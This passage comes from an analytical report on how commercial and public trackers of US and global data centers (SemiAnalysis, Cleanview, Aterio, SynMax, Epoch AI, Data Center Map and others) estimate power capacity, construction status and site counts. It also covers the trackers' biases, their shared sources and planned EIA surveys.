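The comparison is good at catching errors that are large relative to one company's total, such as a missing campus, a building counted twice or a start date that is a year too early. It can't catch errors that cancel out. If the analysts give one of a company's sites 100 MW too much and another 100 MW too little, the total is still correct even though both records are wrong. An overestimate of shipments can also hide an overestimate of capacity.

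Cloud companies pose a further problem because their buildings also house ordinary servers. Analysts have to decide how much of the 900 MW is available for AI chips, and they could close almost any gap by adjusting that share.

SemiAnalysis also risks circular reasoning because it uses estimated shipments to help decide whether a building has reached the fifth stage. If analysts mark a building as live because a customer's chips must have gone somewhere, that building isn't independent evidence that the shipment estimate was right. SemiAnalysis may guard against this, as Epoch does, but it doesn't mention any precautions in its public descriptions.

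#### Promised and delivered megawatts

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis advertised a quarterly score for each large cloud company and neocloud (a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips), comparing the megawatts the company had promised with those it had delivered. By November, its product description no longer mentioned the score. SemiAnalysis now offers its own timeline for each site, with notes on where that differs from the operator's plan. The number of neoclouds it claims to track also fell from more than 100 to more than 20. These changes may be only in the marketing text, so a buyer who wants the score would need to ask whether it still exists.

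### Starting from a permit

Three people at Cleanview spent most of a summer finding the company's first 500 planned data centers, according to its founder, Michael Thomas. They began with public collections of permits, including Virginia's air permits for data centers, a Texas database of operating permits and the environmental-review archives of California counties. In the Texas database, they found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project filed under the name Longhorn Data Center, so a search for only "OpenAI" or "Stargate" could easily have missed them.

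Each discovery then led to others. A permit might name a developer whose website advertised another 20 projects. Investor presentations often gave the megawatts and opening date of each phase. The team also searched local news for other projects in the same county. In New Albany, Ohio, that search led them to an official list of planned sites.

This approach works best where states put permits online and developers want publicity. It is more likely to miss a private company that builds for itself in a state with poor online records. Cleanview now also checks projects against satellite images. This reduces the risk of listing abandoned plans as active, but it doesn't help much with sites nobody has thought to look at.

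By late 2026, Cleanview listed 4,649 data centers on 1,567 US campuses, with a separate record for each building or phase. Customers can see up to three source links per record, so they can often check an entry against the original permit or article. Cleanview's analysts use satellite images to date the start of construction. They look for steel, walls or columns, and don't count a bare concrete slab. Cleanview warns in its documentation that capacity and cost figures may be estimates based on public announcements, but no field marks which ones are. Epoch, by comparison, labels its chip types and quantities as disclosed or estimated.

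A sample record in Cleanview's July 2026 documentation shows why the source links matter. It lists a planned 250 MW data center in Genesee County, New York, and its only source is a trade-news article. At the time, Cleanview's data team reviewed every record before release. Such a review can confirm that the figure matches the article, but not that the developer will build that much capacity.

Cleanview has also used permits to study data centers that generate their own electricity. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 59 data centers that planned to build their own power plants, with about 90 GW of capacity between them. Only 2.2% of that capacity was operating in mid-2026, and 1.2% was under construction. Another 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% had been announced or was in early planning. A tracker that starts from filings can find projects years before they open, but most of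 the capacity it finds hasn't been built yet and may never be.

Cleanview also uses software to watch for changes in public records. In three months of testing, the software recorded more than 10,000 changes to projects, most of them trivial. When the Texas grid operator changed its code for battery projects, the software produced thousands of false updates. Cleanview later used Google's Gemini language model to extract developers, project names and dates from thousands of grid-connection agreements. Cleanview has not published an error rate for those extractions.

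### Estimating power from building size

Many data centers have no public power figure, but their floor area is easy to measure. Aterio, which sells a dataset of US data centers, fills the gaps with a statistical model, described in its *US Data Centers Power Capacity Estimation Model*. The company compiled data on more than 1,000 buildings, including their size, owner, construction status and distance from other data centers. It tested several regression models, which estimate power capacity from such features, and chose an ensemble, which combines several models. It then applied the ensemble to the remaining buildings. Each estimate has an 80% interval, a range that should contain the true capacity four times out of five.

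The model has an R² of 0.97, meaning it accounts for 97% of the variation in power capacity between buildings. Its root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, is 12.72, presumably in megawatts, though Aterio gives no unit. An error of that size would be about 4% of a 300 MW building's capacity and more than a quarter of a 48 MW building's.

#### The Prineville example

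Aterio illustrates the link between electricity use and capacity with Meta's data center in Prineville, Oregon, which used 1,243,306 megawatt-hours in 2023. The arithmetic is:

- 1,243,306 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = an average of 141.9 MW
- 141.9 MW ÷ 0.9 = 157.7 MW, if the average load was 90% of capacity
- 141.9 MW ÷ 0.7 = 202.8 MW, if it was 70%

Aterio's range of 157 to 200 MW is therefore correct apart from rounding, but it comes entirely from the assumed load. At the 60 to 80% load that Epoch considers typical of AI data centers, the same electricity use implies 177 to 237 MW.

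The calculation also assumes that capacity stayed the same all year. Cleanview's *Meta Prineville* lists Building 10 as opening in 2023. A building that opens late in the year adds its full capacity to the campus but little to that year's electricity use, so the calculation underestimates year-end capacity. Cleanview lists 48 MW for both Building 10 and the much older Building 1. Five buildings of that size would exceed Aterio's range, so the two companies probably disagree about this campus.

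The Prineville example doesn't test the regression model either, because it converts a campus's electricity use into capacity, while the model estimates the capacity of individual buildings from their size and other features.

#### Why the fit may not carry over to AI buildings

The R² of 0.97 may overstate how accurately Aterio's model predicts. Aterio doesn't state whether it tested the model on buildings left out of the fitting. It also searched for outliers before comparing models but doesn't make clear whether it removed them. Removing badly fitting buildings would raise the R² without improving predictions for similar buildings. Aterio found these outliers among announced sites, sites under construction and the newest operating buildings, which are the groups most likely to include large AI data centers.

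Floor area predicts power well only if buildings use a similar amount of power per square foot. Cleanview's figures for Prineville's Building 1 work out to about 127 watts per square foot. If an AI company filled a building of the same size with servers that needed twice as much power per square foot, the building's capacity would be 96 MW, but a model based on older buildings might still estimate about 48 MW. Floor area is an even less reliable guide for Colossus 1, which xAI put in a converted warehouse.

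Aterio's chart shows this problem. Power rises more steeply with size for announced and unfinished buildings than for operating ones. Elsewhere, Aterio suggests some outliers use less power for their size because of more efficient cooling and servers, so its explanation of the newest buildings isn't consistent. The model includes construction status, which may correct part of the error. For an AI building, though, a power figure from a permit or the cooling equipment would be better evidence than a model estimate, even one with a narrow interval.

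### Watching the ground

SynMax, a satellite-analysis company, sells a service called Vulcan that monitors the construction of data centers, power plants and gas terminals. It gets much of its project list, including owners and planned opening dates, from the database of its partner IIR Energy. It checks satellite images every week to see whether crews have cleared the land and put up the first structure. SynMax's *Stop Guessing, Start Knowing* (2025) reported that Vulcan covered 86 GW of North American data-center projects in May 2025, out of 112 GW in the IIR database. By December, according to SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update* (2025), it monitored more than 95% of the capacity that IIR listed, which is not the same as 95% of all data-center capacity.

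SynMax sometimes checks sites before IIR has listed them. In August 2025, a developer announced a $25 billion, 1.4 GW campus called Frontier in Shackelford County, Texas, for delivery in the second half of 2026. SynMax's *Data Center Expansion in Focus* (2025) reported no sign of land clearing. The Federation of American Scientists has also found that satellite images contradict some company announcements, and its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on official timelines and permits.

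SynMax treats land clearing as strong evidence that a project will go ahead. Its *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that, out of 136 GW of projects with cleared land, developers had cancelled only one, a 150 MW solar farm. But many of those projects were unfinished, so developers could still cancel them, and a project can stall for years without anyone cancelling it.

#### How SynMax predicts opening dates

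SynMax estimates a project's opening date from how long earlier projects took to build. It doesn't publish the model, but its *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* includes April 2026 forecasts for three data-center buildings whose first structures were already up.

| Building | First structure seen | Median forecast opening | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | 3 March 2026 | 20 April 2027 | 413 |
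| CMH-02-1 | 13 November 2025 | 31 December 2026 | 413 |
| CMH-02-2 | 24 March 2026 | 11 May 2027 | 413 |

SynMax seems to have made its forecasts by adding 413 days to the date of the first structure. A typical construction time is a sensible starting point, but the forecasts don't account for the building's size, builder or pace of construction. CMH-02-2 took 31 days to get from land clearing to its first structure and CMH-02-1 took 124, yet both forecasts fall 413 days after the first structure. Anyone with dated satellite images could reproduce these forecasts, so the observations are probably the valuable part of the product.

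SynMax has since introduced a weekly progress score of 0, 1 or 2, which gives half weight to work before the first structure. SynMax's *Vulcan* demonstrates the score on two Texas campuses, Fermi America's Matador and Crusoe's Goodnight. Goodnight had its first structures by February 2026, while Matador still had none six months after land clearing began. Cleanview's free investigation, *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026), also found that Matador was late. Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) reports that Cleanview estimated the first buildings would not open before May 2027, about a year later than planned. The two companies' agreement makes the delay more credible, but it is weak evidence for the score because SynMax applied the score retroactively to only two sites. A fair test would also count projects that scored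 badly and still opened on time.

#### Checking for heat

An unfinished building can look complete in satellite images, so SynMax also flies drones with thermal cameras. In December 2025, a flight over two Microsoft buildings in Ashburn, Virginia, showed crews still working on units that Vulcan had marked as completed, and SynMax corrected their status.

SynMax and SemiAnalysis disagree about Nebius's campus in Vineland, New Jersey. SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen and colleagues) concluded from the installed chillers that the first 25 MW was delivered around October 2025, and estimated that the whole 50 MW building was complete in January or February 2026. SynMax found from a flight on 9 March that all the rooftop cooling equipment was in place but completely cold, and classed the building as not operational.

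Both could be right if the building was finished but had no servers running. SemiAnalysis notes in *xAI's Colossus 2* that chips start working some time after the data center is operational. However, Knuhtsen and colleagues also say roughly 25 MW was already energized in December, which is harder to reconcile with a cold roof three months later. A single flight might also have happened while the servers were idle. So in these two trackers, a "delivered" building may have its chillers installed but give off no heat.

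### Buyers, prices and free material

The four companies sell to overlapping groups of customers but deliver their data in different ways.

| Tracker | Intended users | Delivery | Price and licence | Free material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Cloud companies, chip and equipment makers, investors | Excel workbook and dashboard, quarterly updates, calls with analysts | By quotation, separate from the newsletter subscription | Some articles with data from the model |
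| Cleanview | Project developers, equipment sellers, investors, analysts, journalists | Website, Excel, and an API for automatic downloads | API plans advertised from $14,000 a year; "flexible license terms" | Project map, building pages, weekly newsletter, report summaries |
| Aterio | Data-center operators, energy planners, policymakers | US dataset | Not given in the model description | Description of the power model |
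| SynMax | Energy traders, investors, suppliers | Dashboard, weekly images, data tables, API | By arrangement | Weekly newsletter, accounts of individual sites |

Cleanview is the easiest of the four to examine without a full subscription. Its free project explorer includes a map of planned US data centers, and Cleanview has offered a seven-day trial of the full platform. It also invites journalists to request access to its data. Its 70-page report on data centers with their own power plants costs $4,900, including the underlying dataset.

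Anyone who wants to republish the data should agree on the licence terms before buying. SemiAnalysis arranges licensing with each customer, and Cleanview's "flexible" terms could cover anything from internal use to publication. Without permission to publish individual records, a researcher may be able to publish a total but not the records others would need to check it.

### How customers may shape the data

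Paying customers influence what a tracker checks. SynMax flies one or two drone missions a week and lets subscribers suggest where. It also estimates for investors how much delays reduce companies' earnings. *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (SynMax, 2026) estimates that each megawatt of delayed capacity costs one of the largest cloud companies $3.5 million in revenue per quarter. This gives SynMax a reason to check the sites of listed companies more carefully than equally large sites that don't affect a share price.

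A company that sells turbines or transformers wants to hear about a project before the developer orders equipment, and may accept many false leads in return for one large sale. A tracker that serves these suppliers has good reason to list projects early. Someone who adds up the planned megawatts it lists to forecast electricity demand would include many projects that never get built.

Commercial rivalry can also affect how trackers present their findings. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a Financial Times report, based on SynMax data, that major projects due in 2026 would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies denied it, and SynMax used the story to advertise its service. SemiAnalysis attacked widespread claims of delays that relied on another research firm, Sightline Climate. Sightline had estimated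 that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW expected in the US in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis countered that two cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW, but its evidence was its own unpublished data.

SemiAnalysis also said that in six months its end-of-2026 forecast had changed by only about 1% for large cloud companies' own buildings in North America, and by less than 5% for colocation. This is compatible with SynMax's findings because SynMax measures delays against the dates that companies or IIR give, and SemiAnalysis had already assumed later dates for many of those projects. The small changes don't prove that SemiAnalysis's forecast is right.

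The opposite argument is that paying customers notice errors and may leave because of them. A cloud company knows the capacity of its own buildings, and a salesperson who calls about a cancelled project learns that the record is out of date. An investor who loses money on a wrong opening date may not renew their subscription. SemiAnalysis's customers can also question its analysts directly. This gives paid trackers a source of corrections that a free database may lack.

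That pressure probably improves the records customers use most, such as those for the next few quarters at large US companies. It does much less for small sites or for older data that nobody trades on. Customers also have no reason to share their corrections with the public. SemiAnalysis publicises its successes, including an early warning about delays at Core Scientific, which builds data centers for the neocloud CoreWeave. It also says it "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. That claim is weaker, because SemiAnalysis made it in June, when the prediction had matched only CoreWeave's own guidance.

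The four companies' product descriptions and published methods don't include a list of past forecasts, both right and wrong, which would be much better evidence than selected successes. A prospective buyer could ask a tracker for its forecasts from a year ago and compare them with the buildings that have opened since.

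## Free directories, public maps and official surveys

Readers can usually find a data center's address, operator and construction status in a free directory or on a public map. Power figures are harder to find. Several free maps take theirs from Epoch AI or other trackers, so a number that appears on three maps may come from a single estimate. US government surveys should eventually add reported electricity use, but EIA plans to publish only totals.

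### Directories that operators fill in

Data Center Map has collected listings since 2007 and now has 13,525 of them from 3,515 operators. Data-center companies use it to advertise to customers and can add and edit their own entries. Staff add missing operators by hand and follow up on tips from users. Software monitors other databases for new or changed sites and queues them for review.

Many listings are incomplete:

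| Field | Listings with an entry | Share of all listings |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 12,634 | 93% |
| Power in MW | 5,010 | 37% |
| Year operational | 3,721 | 28% |
| Total building size | 2,777 | 21% |
| PUE | 962 | 7% |

The sum of the power column therefore omits almost two-thirds of the listings and may count some campuses twice, because a campus and each of its buildings can have separate listings. The directory's description of its data doesn't specify whether the power figure is IT power or facility power, and with so few PUE entries, a reader usually can't convert one to the other.

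Data Center Map is most useful for finding out who runs a building or which companies rent out space in a city. Colocation companies keep their entries up to date because they want customers to find them. A company that builds only for its own use has much less reason to do so, and the directory includes only selected sites from hyperscalers such as Amazon and Meta. It is therefore weakest on many of the largest AI campuses. Mergers and acquisitions are the most common reason for outdated listings, so the named operator may be a previous owner. The green markers on the map show which operators pay for a premium listing, not which sites are larger or better documented.

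Baxtel, a Denver company, sells a similar worldwide dataset of more than 8,000 facilities as a one-time download or an annual subscription. It compiles the records from public filings, information from operators and its own research, and says its coverage is especially deep in rural areas and cryptocurrency mining. It doesn't record tenants, so customers can't tell from its data which AI company uses a building. Baxtel advertises current and planned power capacity for every site, which would make it far more complete than Data Center Map. Prospective customers can check this claim before relying on it by requesting a sample and counting the blank power fields.

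### An atlas built on OpenStreetMap

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas* is a free, downloadable dataset of existing US data centers. The laboratory's researchers take the locations from OpenStreetMap, a world map edited by volunteers, and add each site's county, state and area. The atlas has no fields for power, construction status or chips. It can help show which counties have clusters of data centers, or whether volunteers have already identified an unfamiliar building as a data center.

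The atlas stores sites in three layers: points, buildings and campuses. Some sites are in both the building and campus layers, while others appear only as points. Adding the layers counts some sites twice, but using only one layer leaves others out, so an analyst has to match sites across layers by location first. A site that crosses a county line also has two rows with the same identification number.

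The area figures measure the outline on the map, not the floor space inside. A two-storey building has about twice as much floor space as its outline suggests, while a campus outline can include car parks and empty land. Using these areas in a model that estimates power from floor space, like Aterio's, could give a figure that is much too low for a tall building and much too high for a campus.

### Maps for residents and policymakers

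Several public maps focus on projects where construction hasn't begun. Epoch leaves these out, but residents and campaigners often care about them most. More Than Just Parks' *Data Center Tracker*, from a website about parks and public land, lists 2,182 US sites: 909 operating, 429 under construction and 844 proposed. It separately lists 572 projects that developers or local governments have stopped or paused. Anyone studying how often plans fail needs records of such projects.

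The map also shows how far each site is from the nearest protected public land and offers email alerts about new projects. Its editors require a public record for every entry, but their sources include industry reporting and other data-center trackers as well as planning and utility filings, so an entry may depend on another tracker's research.

Bartz (2026), in *Who's Building That Data Center?*, describes a similar map, Powered By Who, which tracked over 2,100 US data centers in July 2026. Bartz reports that three states account for roughly 70% of its projects. On the More Than Just Parks map, the top three states, Texas, Virginia and Georgia, have 758 of the 2,182 sites, or 35%. The months between the two counts are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Probably either the maps cover different sites or the 70% describes only some of Powered By Who's projects.

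In October 2026, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute launched a tracker of U.S. data centers for researchers and policymakers. *New U.S. Data Center Ecosystem Tracker Brings AI Infrastructure Into View* (Cole, 2026) describes its three dashboards. The first shows each facility's status, power, water use and local opposition. The second divides the country into hexagons 50 kilometres across so users can compare regions. The third compares Virginia's 133 counties and independent cities. The tracker's main strength is that it combines data center records with information about energy, water and policy. However, Cole doesn't name the source of the facility records, so a researcher should ask the institute before using the tracker to confirm a figure from elsewhere.

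### What the US government plans to publish

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) plans a national data-center survey in 2027, but a federal confidentiality law would limit it to publishing aggregate statistics rather than figures for individual sites. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA proposed the survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. The survey would cover every US data center with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity and ask about the previous year's energy use. EIA is taking public comments until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs federal approval.

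The proposal follows the three voluntary pilots that began in March. EIA identified 196 companies in the pilot regions and asked each to report on at least one data center. In an April letter, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote that the agency would study the results, run a second round of pilots in at least three more states and then develop a mandatory national survey. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which had joined Senator Josh Hawley in asking for such a survey, welcomed this as EIA's first commitment to a mandatory one. The November notice doesn't state whether companies will have to answer, and Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

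The survey's usefulness could depend on whether companies have to answer. When a Texas agency asked data-center companies about their water use, fewer than a third responded, according to *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026). But requiring answers can lead to lawsuits. In 2024, EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, then halted the survey after two companies sued, complaining that it was rushed and invasive, Kearney reported for Reuters. The slower process this time gives companies a chance to object before the survey starts.

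Some companies may have expected the survey to make more information public. In May, *Data center site selection strategy update* (Prisco, 2026) advised clients of the law firm Nixon Peabody that the survey would make previously private facts about their data centers "matters of public record". Under the November proposal, EIA would collect those facts but not release them site by site.

The survey would mainly help check a tracker's totals, and couldn't settle a dispute about one campus. An analyst could add up the tracker's US capacity, apply an assumed average load and compare the result with EIA's figure for national electricity use. A large gap would show that the site list, the capacities or the assumed load was wrong, but not which one.

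Other official data may come closer to showing how much electricity individual sites use. Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026) reports that Congress approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December 2026. The act would require utilities to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately, according to Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), explains that EIA would have to change Form 861, its annual survey of utilities, to include computing sites. EIA already publishes much of that form's data by utility. If it also publishes data center sales by utility, the figure for a small utility with one large data center could nearly reveal that site's consumption.

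The same report describes a federally approved requirement for utilities in PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia and Ohio, to enter customers that use 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. The register could help trackers find sites they have missed, but only if the public can see it, and it isn't yet clear whether they will be able to.

### Testing whether two sources are independent

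AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* maps 104 sites. Of these, 96 come from Epoch AI, and the map's editors added eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects. Epoch releases its data under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone republish it with credit. The map credits Epoch, so readers can quickly see that its power figures are Epoch's. A map's credits are the first thing to check, because agreement between two trackers is good evidence only if their figures come from independent sources.

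When databases don't credit their sources, identical unrounded figures strongly suggest a common one. Two analysts who estimated Abilene's power separately might both get about 800 MW, but they would be unlikely to both get 824 MW. Shared mistakes and unusual site names can also suggest a common source.

Trackers that copy data can introduce errors. AIAIAI.FYI describes its power figures as estimates for the whole site, which would make them facility power. It lists Abilene at 824 MW "now" and 1,154 MW "planned" by 1 November 2026, a date that had already passed when the editors updated the map on 18 November. The first figure is Epoch's IT power, and the second is the same capacity expressed as facility power (824 × 1.4 = 1,154). The figures for Google's Pryor campus in Oklahoma, 368 and 442 MW, have the same problem. They differ by a factor of 1.2, Epoch's default peak PUE for hyperscalers.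 At both sites, the difference between the "now" and "planned" figures is cooling and electrical losses rather than planned growth.

Copied data can also go out of date. The 18 November version of the map listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, while Epoch's figure at the end of the month was 1,246 MW. A reader who compared the two could mistake the outdated copy for an independent estimate.

Many trackers mix copied and original information, so the test must be applied to each field. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists the sources behind computecompute.org, a tracker of data centers and their government approvals. The tracker starts from Epoch's two datasets and adds permits from California and Virginia, Irish planning records, county property records and facts that operators publish. UnGovr's staff consult the Pacific Northwest atlas to find sites but don't republish its data, and they don't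 use commercial directories. Every record links to its source. If a site's capacity comes from Epoch and its owner from a county property record, only the ownership information is independent of Epoch.

Even two original estimates can rely on the same source. For example, Epoch and Cleanview both read air permits, so they may have taken a figure from the same application. The table shows how strongly agreement between estimates supports a figure in different cases.

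| What the two sources share | Example | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole estimate | Epoch AI and AIAIAI.FYI | Only that the copy is accurate |
| A document | Two trackers that read the same permit | They read it the same way, but the developer may have changed its plans |
| An assumption | Two estimates that convert IT power with the same peak PUE | The IT power may be right, but the facility power has had no separate check |
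| Only the lead | Aterio reported the Goodnight campus before Epoch had it | The power figure has support if each measured it separately |
| None of these | Epoch's count of cooling fans at Google Omaha and the water flow in the state permit | The cooling capacity is probably about right |

Where a tracker gets its leads matters more for judging its coverage than for judging its power figures. If trackers find sites in each other's lists, those lists will overlap even when all of them have missed the same places. Data Center Map monitors other databases and More Than Just Parks uses other trackers, so both create this problem. A large overlap between such lists therefore doesn't show that they are nearly complete.

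Two datasets from the same organisation can also overlap. Epoch bases its chip total for xAI on its own analysis of xAI's sites, so a match between the two datasets is no evidence that either is right.

#### What a second estimate is worth

Suppose two trackers each estimate a site at 100 MW, both with Epoch's margin of error (a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time). If their errors are unrelated, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low by a given factor, combining the estimates shrinks the margin to 1.4^(1/√2), or about 1.27. The 80% range narrows from 71–140 MW to 79–127 MW.

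If one tracker copied the other, the range stays at 71–140 MW, and finding more copies doesn't narrow it. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both trackers used the same cooling assumptions, the factor is about 1.34, which is only slightly better than with one tracker.

The best checks therefore use different kinds of evidence. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates national electricity use mainly from shipments of computing equipment and the power each device needs. It projects 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. Its model uses some information about the types and locations of data centers, but doesn't calculate the total by adding up the capacity of individual sites. A similar total from a site-based forecast would meaningfully support both estimates. The SemiAnalysis model would be a weaker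 check because it also uses chip shipments.

### Site lists that outsiders can't recheck

Academic papers sometimes rely on site lists that readers can't see. Guidi and colleagues studied 403 large US data centers using data from private providers, which they checked against satellite images. One co-author works at Baxtel, which lists Harvard among its customers, so Baxtel probably supplied at least some of the records. Comparing the study's results with Baxtel's data might therefore not be an independent check.

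Guidi and Dominici, two of the same researchers, later studied 472 sites for *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). They published their code but withheld the sites' identifiers, addresses and coordinates as commercially sensitive. Outsiders can run the code on made-up inputs, or on the real data with permission.

Readers can still check some of the arithmetic. The 472 sites have 20,041 MW of capacity and use an estimated 116 terawatt-hours a year, compared with about 16,080 MW and 82 terawatt-hours in the earlier study's central scenario. If the sites ran at 58% of capacity, as the earlier study assumed, they would use about 102 terawatt-hours. Greater capacity therefore accounts for about 20 of the additional 34 terawatt-hours, and a higher assumed load of about 66% accounts for the other 14.

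The published results don't show why the capacity is greater. If the capacity of the first 403 sites didn't change, the 69 additional sites would average 57 MW each, well above the earlier average of 39.9 MW. The additional sites may be newer and larger buildings, or the researchers may have revised the capacity of sites already on the list. The results don't include site names, so readers can't tell which explanation is right or check whether a campus is listed twice.

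The private list may still be as accurate as a free one. Its compilers may have better information from operators, and the researchers' satellite checks should have caught some errors. As a rough external check, Guidi and Dominici compared their estimate of direct water use with the totals that Google, Microsoft and Meta report, and found them broadly consistent. But the water estimate combines capacity, average load and water use per kilowatt-hour, so errors in them could cancel out. With Epoch's database, a reader can compare two downloaded versions and see which sites account for the additional megawatts.

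## Which sites get in and what counts as one data center

A data center can be missing from a tracker because the compilers never found it or because their rules exclude it. A bitcoin mine in Texas qualifies for Cleanview's database but not for Epoch AI's. A company's server room with a dozen cabinets could qualify for Data Center Map but not for the other two. One entry can also cover a few rooms, a building, a construction phase or a whole campus, depending on the tracker. Counts from two trackers are comparable only if both use the same inclusion rules and the same unit.

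### Who gets in

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that stand near each other, run AI chips and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. It usually expects the buildings to be less than 10 km apart but sets no hard limit. They don't have to share a network.

Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database began operating in 2024 or later. Epoch includes an unfinished site only if construction has started and its analysts see a significant chance of completion. They prioritize the sites with the most computing capacity but set a lower bar outside the United States, so that the database is less dominated by American sites.

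Because the bar for inclusion is lower abroad, foreign sites in the database may be smaller on average than US ones, even if the countries build campuses of similar size. The construction rule limits most future coverage to the next two or three years, so a chart that adds up Epoch's projections is likely to flatten towards the end of the decade even if companies are building faster than ever.

The database also has no fixed minimum size. For its older dataset, GPU Clusters, Epoch AI required a cluster to have at least 1% of the theoretical performance of the largest known cluster when it began operating or, after 2024, the equivalent of at least 1,000 H100s. Anyone who knew a cluster's chips could work out whether it qualified. A site missing from the newer database may be too small, known but not yet added, or unknown to the analysts. Some small sites are included, such as xAI's chips at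 QTS Atlanta, a building with several tenants, which have only 17 MW of IT power and 11,470 H100e in Globaia's copy of the data. But Epoch AI warns that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

Cleanview tracks every kind of US data center: AI and hyperscale campuses, colocation sites, companies' own data centers and crypto mines. It labels none of them as AI because most new campuses can serve both AI and cloud computing. In early November 2026, its fifth-largest operating campus was a 700 MW site in Rockdale, Texas, owned by Riot Platforms, a bitcoin-mining company. The ranking doesn't show how much of that power, if any, runs AI chips.

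Data Center Map has the lowest size threshold of the trackers that publish one, at 10 cabinets (the tall racks that hold servers). The chips in one building at Stargate Abilene would fill about 700 cabinets. The directory mainly covers companies that sell colocation or cloud services, with more limited coverage of enterprise and government sites, so it could list a few rooms in an office tower and miss a government supercomputer. S&P Global's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base* is similarly broad, with more than 13,000 facilities, including hyperscale, colocation and crypto sites.

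Wood Mackenzie's dataset is closer to a list of projects than a list of buildings. Scollard's *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions* describes each data-center row as one announcement of new construction or an expansion. Bradbury's *Difference between Data Center and Data Campus* adds that the company sometimes lists a campus from before 2023 to link a new phase to it. An older data center that isn't expanding may therefore not appear. The dataset includes crypto mines but flags them so users can exclude them.

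Other trackers define their scope more loosely. SemiAnalysis publishes no minimum size, so when its total passed 6,000, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had found new construction, added older sites it had missed or loosened its rule for inclusion. Baxtel's *Datasets* gives no minimum either. Kadoa's *US Datacenter Tracker* counts 2,297 physical sites and leaves out incidental IT rooms inside office buildings.

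| Tracker | Which sites get in | What one record covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Sites worldwide with AI chips, mostly operating since 2024 or later; unfinished sites only if construction has begun and completion has a significant chance | Buildings usually within 10 km that share a chip owner or facility operator |
| Cleanview | US data centers of every kind, including crypto mines | One building, grouped into campuses |
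| Data Center Map | Data centers worldwide with at least 10 cabinets, mostly colocation and cloud | A plot of land, a campus, a multi-tenant building, or a facility, which may be a few rooms |
| Wood Mackenzie | US projects, with crypto mines flagged | A campus, or one announced phase of a one- or two-building data center |
| SemiAnalysis | Colocation and hyperscale facilities worldwide | A facility, with capacity also added up by site, cluster and region |
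| Aterio | US data centers that are operating, under construction or announced | One building |
| Baxtel | Facilities worldwide, including crypto mines and rural sites | A facility |
| Kadoa | US sites, without incidental IT rooms | One physical site |

### One campus, many counts

Suppose a developer owns and runs a US campus of four buildings, all open since 2025. An AI company fills buildings A, B and C with its own chips. Three colocation companies share building D. Each runs its own rooms with more than 10 cabinets, and none of them has AI chips. The developer announced A and B as one project, and C and D as another a year later.

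| Tracker | Count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1 | It makes no distinction between a campus and a single building, and building D adds no AI computing |
| Cleanview | 4 | It counts buildings, so the three tenants in D make no difference |
| Data Center Map | 6 | It counts A, B, C and each tenant's rooms as facilities |
| Wood Mackenzie | 2, plus a campus record | Each announcement gets a data-center row |
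| Kadoa | 1 | It counts physical sites |

Data Center Map's figure depends on how its staff arrange the entries. Under its rules, a campus can contain facilities but not a multi-tenant building, so building D needs an entry outside the campus. The campus, the four buildings and the three tenants make eight listings. Two of them, the campus and building D, have no parent entry, so the directory's count of "unique locations" is two. Its count of "unique facilities", which it uses on its website, is six.

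The directory also lets a facility contain another facility, for example when a wholesale landlord leases part of a building to a colocation company. If the staff entered D that way, the facility count would exclude the three tenants and total four. If they knew about the campus but not how many buildings it had, they would count it as one facility.

In Wood Mackenzie's data, if the developer later adds power to A and B, a third row appears with the same project number as the first. A user who wants the number of data centers therefore has to count distinct project numbers instead of rows. Scollard's examples show that the campus record also includes the megawatts of its phases, so adding campus and data-center rows counts the same power twice.

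Epoch's unit leaves room for judgment. If a tenant in building D installed AI chips, the analysts could add the chips to the campus record, because the same developer operates the whole site, or give the tenant a separate record, as they did for xAI at QTS Atlanta. A similar choice arises when a company expands nearby. Aterio reported that xAI had acquired a third large building near its Colossus data centers in the Memphis area. A database of buildings would add a row for it, but a database of campuses could treat it as a new site or as an expansion of an existing one.

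Some rankings use an even larger unit. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis also ranks "AI supercomputers" in which several campuses, linked by fast networks, train a model together. In such a list, a group of mid-sized campuses could outrank the largest single campus.

### Why Cleanview's count more than doubled

In June 2026, Cleanview listed 1,897 US data centers. On 6 November, it listed 4,592 buildings on 1,532 campuses. Someone who compared 1,897 with 4,592 would conclude that the number of data centers had grown by 142% in five months.

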